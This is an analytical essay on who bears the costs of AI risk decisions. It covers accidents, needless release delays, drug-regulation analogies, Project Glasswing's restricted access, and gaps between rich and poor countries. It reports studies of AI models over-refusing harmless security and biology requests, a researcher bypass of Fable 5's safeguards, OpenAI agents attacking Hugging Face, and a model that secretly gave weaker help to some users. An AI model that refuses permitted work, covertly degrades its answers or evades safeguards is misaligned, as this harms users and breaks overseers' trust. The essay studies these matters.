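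The incidents also provide little evidence about public release. Delangue has argued that blocking releases would not solve the problem, because "These problems happened on unreleased models" (Benzinga, *Hugging Face CEO Calls for Mandatory Disclosure of AI Cyberattacks*, 2026). He has a point, since withholding a dangerous model does not avert all the harm if the company keeps training and testing it. But a release would give the same abilities to many more people, some of whom would deliberately use them to cause harm, and the incidents don't show who would bear the resulting losses.

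Release and private testing also differ in who benefits. Hugging Face and the Australian government could at least have used a released model. Outsiders benefit from a private test only indirectly, if the developer uses the results to make its products safer.

### From a small loss to a large one

Hugging Face had unusually good prospects of compensation because OpenAI had identified its own agents as the attackers and could easily have paid $100 million. Yet no payment is known, which suggests that victims of small accidents will often bear their own costs. This is weaker evidence about large accidents, whose victims would have much more reason to sue and fewer reasons to protect a business relationship.

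OpenAI's own losses are a poor guide to who would bear the losses from a catastrophe. A two-week pause costs the company about the same whether it follows $10 million of damage or $10 billion, and a firm with $500 billion to lose can bear at most 5 percent of a $10 trillion disaster. Developers' visible losses in 2026 are therefore consistent both with developers paying heavily for small accidents and with outsiders bearing nearly all of a catastrophe.

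The delays in telling victims may be more likely to recur in a larger disaster, because they came from ordinary habits, such as treating a break-in as a technical matter and sending the news to a general inbox. A disaster on the scale of the earlier examples might not be obvious at the start. If a dangerous agent had spread from the Medicare portal to other systems, OpenAI would not have warned the Australian government for 83 days, and Australians would have borne more of the damage with each day of delay.

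## Who pays when a release is delayed without need

Hugging Face and the Australian government suffered because a developer went ahead with something dangerous. Outsiders can also suffer when a developer holds back something safe, and simple arithmetic suggests they bear most of that loss. In a hypothetical example, a new model would be worth $12 billion over a year on the market, and its developer would keep 5 percent of that value. A needless one-month delay would cost $1 billion, of which the developer would lose $50 million and everyone else $950 million.

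The $1 billion figure is right only if the month is lost permanently, for instance because a better model will replace this one on a fixed date. If the replacement also slips by a month, people get the same $12 billion, one month later. At an interest rate of 5 percent a year, that delay costs about $50 million, plus a similar loss on each later model that slips. The counterclaim can therefore overstate the loss even if it is right about who bears it.

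### From daily deaths to the deaths a delay causes

Interest cannot compensate someone who dies waiting for a release. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. He is writing about AI so far beyond human ability that it might cure nearly every disease, and he compares people's life expectancy with and without it. An ordinary release is a much smaller step. Each day of delay would lead to 170,000 deaths only if the withheld model would prevent every death on Earth from the day of its release.

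A more careful estimate multiplies the daily deaths by three further numbers:

deaths due to delay = 170,000 × *t* × *f* × *r*

Here *t* is the length of the delay in days, *f* is the fraction of deaths that the model would eventually prevent, and *r* is the fraction of the delay that reaches patients. If a model arrives 30 days late but the treatments it leads to arrive only six days late, *r* is one-fifth. With these values and an *f* of 1 percent, the result is 10,200 deaths. The values of *f* and *r* are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them.

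| Delay | Deaths preventable (*f*) | Delay passed on (*r*) | Deaths due to delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1% | 20% | 10,200 |
| 18 days | 1% | 20% | 6,120 |
| 365 days | 1% | 20% | 124,100 |
| 30 days | 0.01% | 20% | 102 |
| 30 days | 10% | 20% | 102,000 |
| 30 days | 1% | 0% | 0 |
| 30 days | 1% | 100% | 51,000 |
| 30 days | 100% | 100% | 5,100,000 |

One percent means saving about 620,000 people a year, roughly as many as malaria kills. That one percent has to exclude lives that doctors and scientists could save with the best model they already have.

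If a drug needs ten years of trials and a scientist discovers it a month late, patients get it a month late, so the long process of bringing medicines to patients does not make *r* small. The delay disappears only if something else would have held the drug up anyway, such as a shortage of trial volunteers or an unfinished factory. Poor access to care affects *f* rather than *r*, because a patient who lives far from any clinic gains nothing from a new drug whenever it arrives.

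There is little evidence for estimating *f* for a frontier model. HLTH (2026) relays Anthropic's claim that researchers using its Mythos 5 model sped up parts of drug discovery. That is a company's account of the earliest stage of drug development, and many promising compounds later fail in trials, so we can't infer from it how many patients will live longer.

A delay that causes 10,200 deaths may still be worthwhile. If a disaster would kill a million people, reducing its probability by two percentage points saves 20,000 lives on average. Reducing it by only a tenth of a point saves 1,000, which is far too few to justify the delay.

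### Fewer new drugs after 1962

The best evidence on the harm caused by caution comes from medicine, where governments have held back products for safety reasons for decades. Before 1962, an American drug company had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, and the agency had at most 180 days to object. In 1962 Congress required proof that the drug worked, removed the deadline and gave the FDA control over clinical trials.

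Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the number of new chemical compounds reaching the market fell from an average of 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70. To estimate what would have happened without the 1962 law, he related the number of new drugs in earlier years to the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors and the stock of existing drugs. This relationship predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the entire drop to the law. He then compared the consumer surplus patients lost on effective drugs with the money they no longer wasted on useless ones. He concluded that patients' net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on all their drug spending.

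His projection could be wrong because it rests on only 15 years of data. The number of new drugs had also already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 shortly before the law changed, which he attributes to market conditions. But a comparison with Britain supports him: the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, and only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

The article leaves out drug safety, which Peltzman covered in a larger study. According to a summary in Reason (1973), he calculated that delaying a typical major advance, such as streptomycin for tuberculosis, would cost about $1 billion. Two more years of testing would bring a benefit of about $100 million if it prevented a typical drug disaster, such as thalidomide, a medicine that caused severe birth defects. He considered the costly delay at least as likely as the prevented disaster. (The FDA had in fact kept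 thalidomide off the American market under the old law.)

On those figures, a missed danger is only a tenth as bad as a false alarm, so the formula 1/(1 + *L*) gives a risk limit of 91 percent. The earlier AI example assumed that a missed danger was 100 times worse than a false alarm, which gave a limit of just under 1 percent. Peltzman's result therefore doesn't automatically apply to AI. A bad drug harms the people who take it and sometimes their children, but the harm doesn't spread to others. For AI systems whose worst failures are similarly contained, the comparison with drugs is a good argument for releasing them quickly.

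### The right standard depends on who is waiting

Peltzman asked whether the FDA's rules were too strict overall, while Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, asked which patients they were too strict for. A conventional drug trial allows a 2.5 percent chance that an ineffective drug will pass. The researchers used American data on the burden of 25 leading causes of death to weigh the harm of approving an ineffective drug against the harm of rejecting an effective one. They then calculated the approval threshold and trial size that would minimize total harm to current and future patients.

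| Disease | Best chance of passing an ineffective drug |
|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 8.1% |
| Conventional standard | 2.5% |
| Prostate cancer | 1.2% |

The conventional standard does great harm to people dying of pancreatic cancer, who risk little by trying a drug that may not work. Prostate cancer patients would be better off with a stricter standard. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) later published a journal version of the study under the same title. The thresholds depend on how the researchers valued side effects and lost years of life. They assumed that every ineffective drug has side effects, which if anything makes their thresholds too strict.

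A patient with pancreatic cancer who accepts a greater risk is mostly risking her own health. A biologist may have equally good reasons for wanting an unrestricted AI model, but some of the risk falls on people who will never use it. Her need is a reason to find a way to give her access, but it doesn't show that those people should accept the risk of giving everyone access.

Drug regulation also gives evidence about who gains from speed. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts, companies pay the FDA fees that fund faster reviews. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* estimates that the acts were worth $11 billion to $13 billion to drug companies and $5 billion to $19 billion to consumers, depending on how much market power patents gave the companies. The companies therefore received between 37 and 72 percent of the total. If AI developers' share of the gains from speed is close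 to that range, they lose about as much from a needless delay as outsiders do, and the split of $50 million to $950 million is badly wrong.

### Golden Rice

In the opposite case, the maker expects hardly any profit from the product. One example is Golden Rice, which is genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, a substance the body turns into vitamin A. Its inventors arranged for poor farmers to grow it without paying royalties, so the inventors would lose very little from a needless delay. Those harmed would mostly be children in families that eat little besides rice, since a lack of vitamin A can blind or kill them.

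Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition*, estimated that India lost about 1.4 million years of life over a decade because it had not introduced Golden Rice. They also inferred from the delay that, if the government was acting rationally, it must have believed approval would bring costs of at least $199 million a year, allowing for the value of waiting to learn more before an irreversible decision. They interpreted this figure as a measure of the opposition's power.

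Their estimate treats the rice as available since the early 2000s. In *Disembedding Grain*, Stone and Glover (2017) dispute this for the Philippines, where the crop was closest to release. They argue that the main obstacle was breeding the new trait into varieties that grow well there. If the same was true in India, farmers would have had to wait for much of that time even with immediate approval. In the earlier formula, *r* would then be well below 100 percent, and the opponents would have caused only part of the loss.

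### Harmless requests that safeguards refuse

AI users often encounter a smaller kind of false alarm, when a released model's safeguards refuse a harmless request because it resembles a dangerous one.

Defenders against cyberattacks are especially likely to ask for things that sound dangerous. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from an American competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2 percent of the requests overall, counting vague, generic answers as refusals. They refused 43.8 percent of requests for help hardening a system against attack and 34.3 percent of those about analysing malicious software.

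The models refused 21.8 percent of requests from students who explained that they had permission, compared with 11.6 percent from those who didn't. When the researchers removed the explanations from the first group's requests, the rate fell to 13.7 percent. Attackers often claim to have permission too, so training may have made the models more likely to refuse requests that include the claim. Current models may behave differently, but Hugging Face's staff had a similar problem in July 2026. If a refusal slows down a hospital's security team, the patients may lose as much as the team does.

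Biologists face even greater differences between models. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 protein-design tasks, in groups of three that differed only in their target. One target was a harmless human protein, another was a protein from a dangerous microbe, and the third was either a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled microbes. Some models refused less than 1 percent of the tasks, and one refused about 95 percent.

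The models that refused most were not always the best at recognising danger. Weidener and colleagues scored each model by its refusal rate on the most dangerous targets minus its refusal rate on the harmless ones. Grok 4.20 had the best score but ranked seventh for refusals overall. Claude Opus 4.7 was more restrictive than earlier versions but refused no more of the most dangerous tasks, and its score was 65 percent lower. The researchers work for a company that builds AI for science, which would benefit from fewer refusals, and they didn't measure how much research the refusals prevented. A scientist can often switch to another model, but a refusal partway through an automated process can stop all of it.

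Developers sometimes knowingly block harmless requests. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a weaker model. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that the alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months. In effect, people with harmless biology questions went without the stronger model's answers so that everyone else could use it sooner.

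*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small anonymous test, found that Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 of 120 academic multiple-choice questions. These included all 15 high-school biology questions, one of which was about natural selection in giraffes, but only 11 of the 15 virology questions. The older Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120, so a student who switched to it would have lost very little.

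In August, about two months after the launch, Anthropic cut blocked biology requests by about 85 percent. Professional biologists gained much less from the change, because Fable 5 still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, which Anthropic considers useful for both medicine and weapons. Anthropic has since enrolled the first participants in a programme that gives life scientists wider access. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* also acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some beneficial research.

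### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Three days after the launch, everyone lost access to Fable 5. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected customers. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it cut off Americans as well. Its foreign employees also lost access, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

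The cause was a report that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested could write the same exploit code. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

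If Anthropic's tests are right, attackers could already get this help elsewhere, and the suspension was probably a false alarm. But the company had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion, and the government did not explain its concern in detail in the order. The bypass was real, and Anthropic trained a new safeguard that blocks it more than 99 percent of the time. A suspension of a few days might have been reasonable while experts worked out what the technique could do, even if their findings were reassuring.

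The suspension of Fable 5 cost users little for the number of people affected. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, but they lost it after only three days and could still use Opus 4.8 or a rival's model. The Stanford project's latest figure for the value of AI tools to American consumers is $183 billion a year, so losing every tool for 18 days would cost them about $9 billion. If Fable 5 made AI 2 percent more valuable to them, its suspension cost them about $180 million. The loss could have been more serious for some businesses that had already built the model into their work.

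Some of the burden on users continued after the suspension ended. Anthropic said the new safeguard would block more harmless requests during routine programming. In September it released Fable 5.1. Anthropic says this model's safeguards block 60 percent fewer harmless cybersecurity requests by mistake, partly because users are now allowed to look for vulnerabilities with it.

### Why the victims are hard to see

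Fable 5 is an unusually clear case because people used it both before and after its suspension. A developer that never releases a model never finds out whether it would have been harmless. Even a later release without incident proves little if the developer improved the safeguards in the meantime, as Anthropic did.

A delay can be the right decision even if it turns out to be unnecessary. A developer with a risk limit of 1 percent should hold back a model that has a 2 percent chance of being dangerous. If it makes 100 such decisions, about 98 will be false alarms. So many false alarms don't show that a developer is too cautious. We would also need to know how likely the dangers had seemed and how bad they would have been.

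A family whose child was harmed by thalidomide could find out what had caused the injury, but a family that lost someone to a disease for which nobody had developed a drug had no reason to blame the FDA. A Cato Institute essay on American drug regulation finds no obvious way to tell whether the agency approves or rejects drugs too readily, and describes policymakers' cold response to attempts to find out.

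AI users can be in the same position even while using a model. Anthropic originally made Fable 5 secretly give weaker help to people who seemed to be developing advanced AI models. A researcher could have got a poor answer and blamed the model's ability or her own instructions. After complaints, Anthropic agreed to tell users when this happened. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the company's admission that "We made the wrong tradeoff". Telling users doesn't remove the restriction, but it lets them complain or use something else.

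### When people can make up the lost time

A student whose biology question is blocked can ask another model, and a company that postpones a project for a month can often catch up. But the loss from a delay is permanent if a patient dies or an attacker exploits a flaw before defenders find it. The harm from delay is clearest in an epidemic, because each infection can lead to others, so a vaccine also protects people who never receive it. *Peltzman Revisited* concludes that accelerating vaccine approval in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

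A delay can also do permanent damage by discouraging people from developing a product at all. Companies probably never developed many of the drugs missing from Peltzman's figures, because testing had become too expensive. A month's pause on one AI model is unlikely to have this effect, but years of uncertainty about whether any biology model could be released might persuade companies to work on something else.

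Developers can sometimes avoid the permanent losses without ending the delay for everyone. If security staff get a model first, they may fix a flaw before attackers can use the same model to find it. But this helps only the organisations that get access, and the people who depend on other organisations have to wait.

### What the developer loses

A delay costs the developer revenue. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $2.3 billion every 18 days. It lost much less than that during the Fable 5 suspension because it could still sell its other models. If it lost 5 percent of its sales, the cost was about $115 million, nearly two-thirds of the $180 million estimated for American consumers. Both figures rest on invented percentages, but they show that a developer's loss need not be trivial compared with its users'.

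The developer may lose more than anyone else if its customers go to a rival. In the earlier example of a model that takes customers from a competitor, withholding it would cost users $1 billion and the developer $3 billion, and the competitor would keep that $3 billion. The order against Anthropic was similar because OpenAI could keep selling GPT-5.5, which Anthropic said could find the same kind of vulnerabilities. If the government had delayed every developer's new models equally, none would have lost customers to the others, and each would have lost only its share of the value its own model would have created. A developer therefore has much more reason to resist a delay that applies only to it.

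Some false alarms do a developer very little harm, or even help it. The hidden restriction on AI research affected people who might build competing models. Fortune (2026) reports that Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that if Anthropic wanted to slow AI's self-improvement, it should stop using its best model for such work and let everyone else use it. Blocking school biology questions annoyed many paying customers, and Anthropic largely fixed the problem within two months. Academic biologists are a much smaller market, and the patients who might eventually benefit from their work are not Anthropic's customers.

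## Restricted release and the organisations left without access

A developer can also give a model to some organisations and not to others. It has a particular reason to do this when the model can find software flaws, because that ability helps both attackers and defenders. By choosing who gets the model first, the developer decides who can fix flaws before attackers have a similar tool, and who has to wait.

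### Claude Mythos Preview and its first users

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model of this kind, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to make it generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model could often find a flaw and work out how to exploit it, usually without human guidance. Anthropic had not trained it specifically to do this. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ready to Offer Mythos to British Banks* (2026) reports the company's explanation that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing flaws.

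Anthropic held the model back because it had no safeguards that could reliably block the most dangerous requests. It also expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), and thought they might release them without such safeguards. Its restricted release, Project Glasswing, was meant to let the defenders of important software find and fix flaws before those models arrived.

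Anthropic named eleven outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. All eleven are headquartered in the United States. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but Anthropic did not give their names or countries in its announcement. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Participants would pay for any further use.

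Some of the partners had business ties to Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to its models through their cloud services. These companies also maintain some of the most widely used software in the world, so any sensible list would probably have included them, and their inclusion isn't evidence of favouritism. But the ties are a reason for someone other than the developer to have a say in the list. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run such work.

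### Who got access later

Access outside the United States widened more slowly than Anthropic expected.

- On 16 April Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK, Ireland and northern Europe, said that British financial institutions would get Mythos within a week (Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026)).
- On 21 April sources expected banks elsewhere in Europe to get it within days or weeks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026).
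- On 13 May a source expected Japan's three largest banks to have it in about two weeks, according to Reuters' *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks* (2026). Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model* was more cautious, reporting only that American officials would "positively consider" it.
- On 29 May British banks still had no access, as Milliken (2026), in *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says*, reported.
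- On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access.
- By 14 July only a very small number of banks in Britain had access, mainly the British operations of American lenders, according to Seers, in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*. The head of one of Britain's largest banks said that the big British lenders had no date for it.
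- On 21 August Anthropic let companies with its Enterprise plan scan their own code with a successor, Mythos 5, though they could not question the model directly.
- On 6 October it opened a programme with three levels of access, for which security professionals can apply.

It is unclear whether the Japanese banks got access on schedule. American banks did not have to wait as long. JPMorganChase was the only one Anthropic named at first, but Bank of America had also been in the project from the start, according to a source cited in Antena 3's *Băncile europene ar putea primi acces la Mythos, modelul AI al Anthropic*.

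### The American government's influence

The US government wanted wider access to Mythos for itself and also influenced who else could have it. In late April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to 120 companies, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* explains that about 70 companies would have been new, for a total of about 120, and gives security and a shortage of computing power as the government's reasons. Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

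The government's opposition did not prevent a larger expansion. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June and said it had worked closely with the government for several weeks beforehand. British banks still did not have access. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said Anthropic was willing to give them a trial but that the matter had been "somewhat caught up in the process with the U.S. administration". He could not explain why the process differed between AI companies.

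The order of 12 June that led to the suspension of Fable 5 also barred foreign nationals from Mythos 5. Anthropic said that its other models were unaffected, so Project Glasswing's members could presumably keep using Mythos Preview. At the end of June Anthropic got permission to release Mythos 5 to trusted American organisations. By mid-July it had also begun to supply organisations abroad, in coordination with the US government. A bank in an allied country could therefore meet Anthropic's security requirements and still have to wait for a decision by the US government.

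An organisation given early access to one model could also be denied it for a later one. The UK's AI Security Institute evaluated Mythos Preview in April, but Anthropic reportedly left the institute out of pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1, which was released in September. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, notes that this was the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute from such tests.

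### Objections from the excluded

Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, called in April for all institutions to have access to Mythos, to keep competition fair and prevent misuse. His point about competition is good, because access can directly save a bank money. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped one partner bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. Nagel's argument about misuse is weaker, since giving the model to every institution would also give more people the chance to misuse or leak it.

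Nagel's colleague Michael Theurer wanted European governments to approach Anthropic, "or rather the United States", according to Reuters' *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says* (2026). He argued that banks knew about the threat but could not test which of their weaknesses the model would find (it-daily's *Banks worried*). In July the European Central Bank gave euro zone banks four months to draw up plans against AI-enabled attacks, Canepa reported in *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences*. Any bank that still lacked access had to draw up its plan without testing the model on its own systems.

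Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) raises the broader objection that most governments, central banks and organisations could come to depend on American companies for their security, and that without access they also lack the information to prepare for a crisis. The article was published a day after the June expansion, which weakens its statement that "the rest of the world is excluded". The concern about dependence remains, because a country can lose its access if either the American company or the American government changes its mind.

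The International Monetary Fund paper *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI could multiply the effects of an attack because financial institutions share technology and service providers. It also argues that private firms have limited incentives to manage cyber risk adequately, and calls for more international coordination. If the warning is right, leaving a bank without access also endangers the banks connected to it, including some that have access. Bailey likewise said that no country could deal with the problem by protecting only its own banks.

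Small lenders in developing countries are even further from getting access. FinDev Gateway's *FinDev Guide to Mythos*, written for providers of financial services to the poor, says it is unclear whether or how Project Glasswing's protections will reach microfinance lenders, mobile money operators and community banks. Many of these could not afford to build equivalent defences, and their countries' cybersecurity rules are often inadequate. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A village lender would not qualify on that basis, even if an attack wiped out all its customers' savings.

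### Fixes that protect people without access

Anthropic replies that people can benefit from Mythos without using it. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a microfinance lender in Kenya that runs Windows gets the fix too. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, according to *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (Anthropic, 22 May 2026). Anyone who installed that version got the fixes free.

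The reply is particularly strong for suppliers that serve many small institutions. In July 2024, a ransomware attack on a single technology provider in India disrupted payments at nearly 300 small institutions, according to FinDev Gateway. Giving that provider a tool like Mythos might have protected all of them. Anthropic has also reported flaws in software that matters to poor countries, including one in DHIS2, which many of their health ministries use to manage health data.

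The protection outsiders have received depends on how many flaws have been fixed. The best figures are for open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect and use. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the flaws it has reported to maintainers of this software, and Openwall (2026) preserves the first version.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
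| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws fixed | 6% | 12% |

Almost seven months after the announcement, maintainers had fixed 629 of the reported flaws, about one in eight. The count includes flaws found by other Claude models, so not all of the fixes are due to Mythos. Another 3,200 or so of the reports went out without an independent check and may include false alarms. In total, Anthropic had collected almost 38,000 possible flaws, most of which nobody outside the company had reviewed.

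Too few people are available to check and repair flaws, and many of them are volunteers. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, but by then maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported. The average probably covers only flaws already fixed, in which case it makes the process look much faster than it was.

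Outside experts have questioned the figures. The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing enough detail. Anthropic's headline count of fixed flaws was 421, but Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found only 202 in its detailed ledger. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as serious and the maintainers only 51.3 percent. Garrity's employer sells information about vulnerabilities, but he used Anthropic's own records. In November Anthropic lowered some of its totals after finding that many reported flaws were duplicates.

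A fix also protects users only after they install it. Anthropic publishes no figures on installation and warns that a fix from the maintainers does not mean that many users have it. The delay could be long for wolfSSL, a security library in billions of devices. Mythos found a flaw in it that would have let attackers impersonate a bank's website. The maintainers have fixed the flaw, but the owner of an old router may have to wait for the manufacturer to pass the fix on, if it ever does. Security companies help by telling their customers what to update. *ProjectGlasswing Disclosure Vulnerability Security Update Advisory (Anthropic)*, from the South Korean firm AhnLab, lists 16 affected products, including wolfSSL.

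A software fix can temporarily increase the danger for people who update late. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, then attack anyone still using the old one. Organisations with few technical staff are the most likely to update late.

Shared fixes also don't repair flaws in a bank's own software or network setup. For those, the bank needs a tool it can use itself, though this need not be Mythos. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used Opus 4.7, a model on general release, to fix more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code. The disadvantage of exclusion is therefore the gap in ability between Mythos and the best model an outsider can get. Anthropic says this gap is largest for the most sophisticated flaws.

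### Verified access at OpenAI

OpenAI also restricted its cyber models, but relied more on checking who applicants were. In April it released GPT-5.4-Cyber, which PYMNTS describes as designed to spare security professionals the obstacles they meet in standard AI tools. A limited release of GPT-5.5-Cyber followed. OpenAI gave the European Commission access and offered "trusted access" to defenders who verified their identity, according to Chatham House. In effect, ordinary users had the standard safeguards, verified defenders had more freedom, and a smaller group had the specialised model.

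Under this arrangement a small organisation can get access without being important enough for the developer to invite it, but it must know that the programme exists, prove that its work is legitimate and have staff who can use the model. A security consultancy in London can meet these conditions more easily than a community bank in rural India. Even with OpenAI's programme in place, Chatham House concluded that most countries were shut out.

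Anthropic has since moved in the same direction. Its programme for verified security professionals began with weaker models and had extended to Mythos 5.1 by October. Liu, a blogger who had enrolled in OpenAI's programme, applied to Anthropic's in September and found it similar (*Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*). The two companies now differ less in whom they admit than they did in April, when Anthropic chose its partners itself.

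### Why small defenders come last

An invented example shows why a developer that cared only about the public might still leave small organisations out. Suppose 200 of 100,000 organisations get access to a model. The figures are each organisation's chance of a serious breach over the next year.

| | Organisations with access | Organisations without access |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets the model | – | 2% |
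| 200 organisations get it | 1% | 1.8% |
| Everyone gets it, including attackers | 5% | – |

The excluded organisations are safest under restricted release. It keeps the model away from attackers, and shared fixes reduce these organisations' risk of a breach from 2 percent to 1.8 percent. But their risk would be 1 percent if they had the model and attackers did not. The 0.8-point difference amounts to about 800 breaches a year among them.

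Each new member slightly raises the chance that the model will leak. A leak would raise almost everyone's risk of a breach from 1.8 percent to 5 percent, causing about 3,200 more breaches. Admitting one small bank prevents 0.008 breaches on average, so it is worthwhile only if the bank's chance of leaking the model is below 1 in 400,000. A software company whose repairs would cut the risk of 10,000 customers by 0.2 percentage points prevents 20 breaches, so it is worth admitting even if its chance of leaking the model is as high as 1 in 160. This is a reasonable argument for starting with companies like Microsoft, even though a breach at the small bank may do its customers just as much harm.

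The developer can give many more organisations access if it limits what each can do with the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes an attempt to do this, in which customers receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but cannot instruct the model, so they can't ask it to write an attack. Anthropic is also working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into products that hospitals and utilities already use. This could eventually help organisations that would never pass Anthropic's checks, if they can afford the products.

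Most defenders have to wait for access to the most advanced cyber tools. In June, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need these tools, but it had admitted only about 200 organisations by then. Restricting release lowers the chance of a missed danger for all of them, but those without access give up the most protection. Anthropic gives up less, because it can charge the organisations it admits and sell other models to the rest.

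The restriction could also be a false alarm. Some cybersecurity experts told Reuters that fears of unfettered hacking with Mythos were overstated. In the example, general release might have lowered everyone's risk to 1.5 percent because defenders made better use of the model than attackers did. Restricting it would then cause about 300 additional breaches a year, all at organisations without access.

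## Benefits and exposure in rich and poor countries

Small lenders in poor countries were last in line for the best cyber tools. Critics argue more broadly that poor countries gain less from AI than rich countries do, are more exposed to its disasters, and have less say over what developers release. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because a country can do badly on one and well on another.

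### Where the profits and taxes go

Nearly all the leading developers are American or Chinese. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI as American and DeepSeek and Alibaba as Chinese. They note that the next tier, such as Mistral in France and G42 in the United Arab Emirates, is also based in wealthy countries. A few rich countries also hold most of the advanced chips, so other countries have to rent computing power from them.

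When a teacher in Ghana pays for a chatbot, most of her money leaves the country. Her government may also get little tax from the company, because multinationals can transfer software and patents to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and record their profits there. This costs rich countries revenue too, but the United States can at least tax the salaries of AI developers' staff and the gains on their shares.

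### Who uses AI

Use is spread more widely than profit. Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI tool each quarter in the Global North (roughly the rich countries) and the Global South (roughly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America). The first-quarter figures below come from Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) and Arab News' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026), and the second-quarter figures come from Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026).

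| | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| Global North | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| Gap | 12.1 points | 12.6 points |
| North's rate divided by South's | 1.79 | 1.78 |

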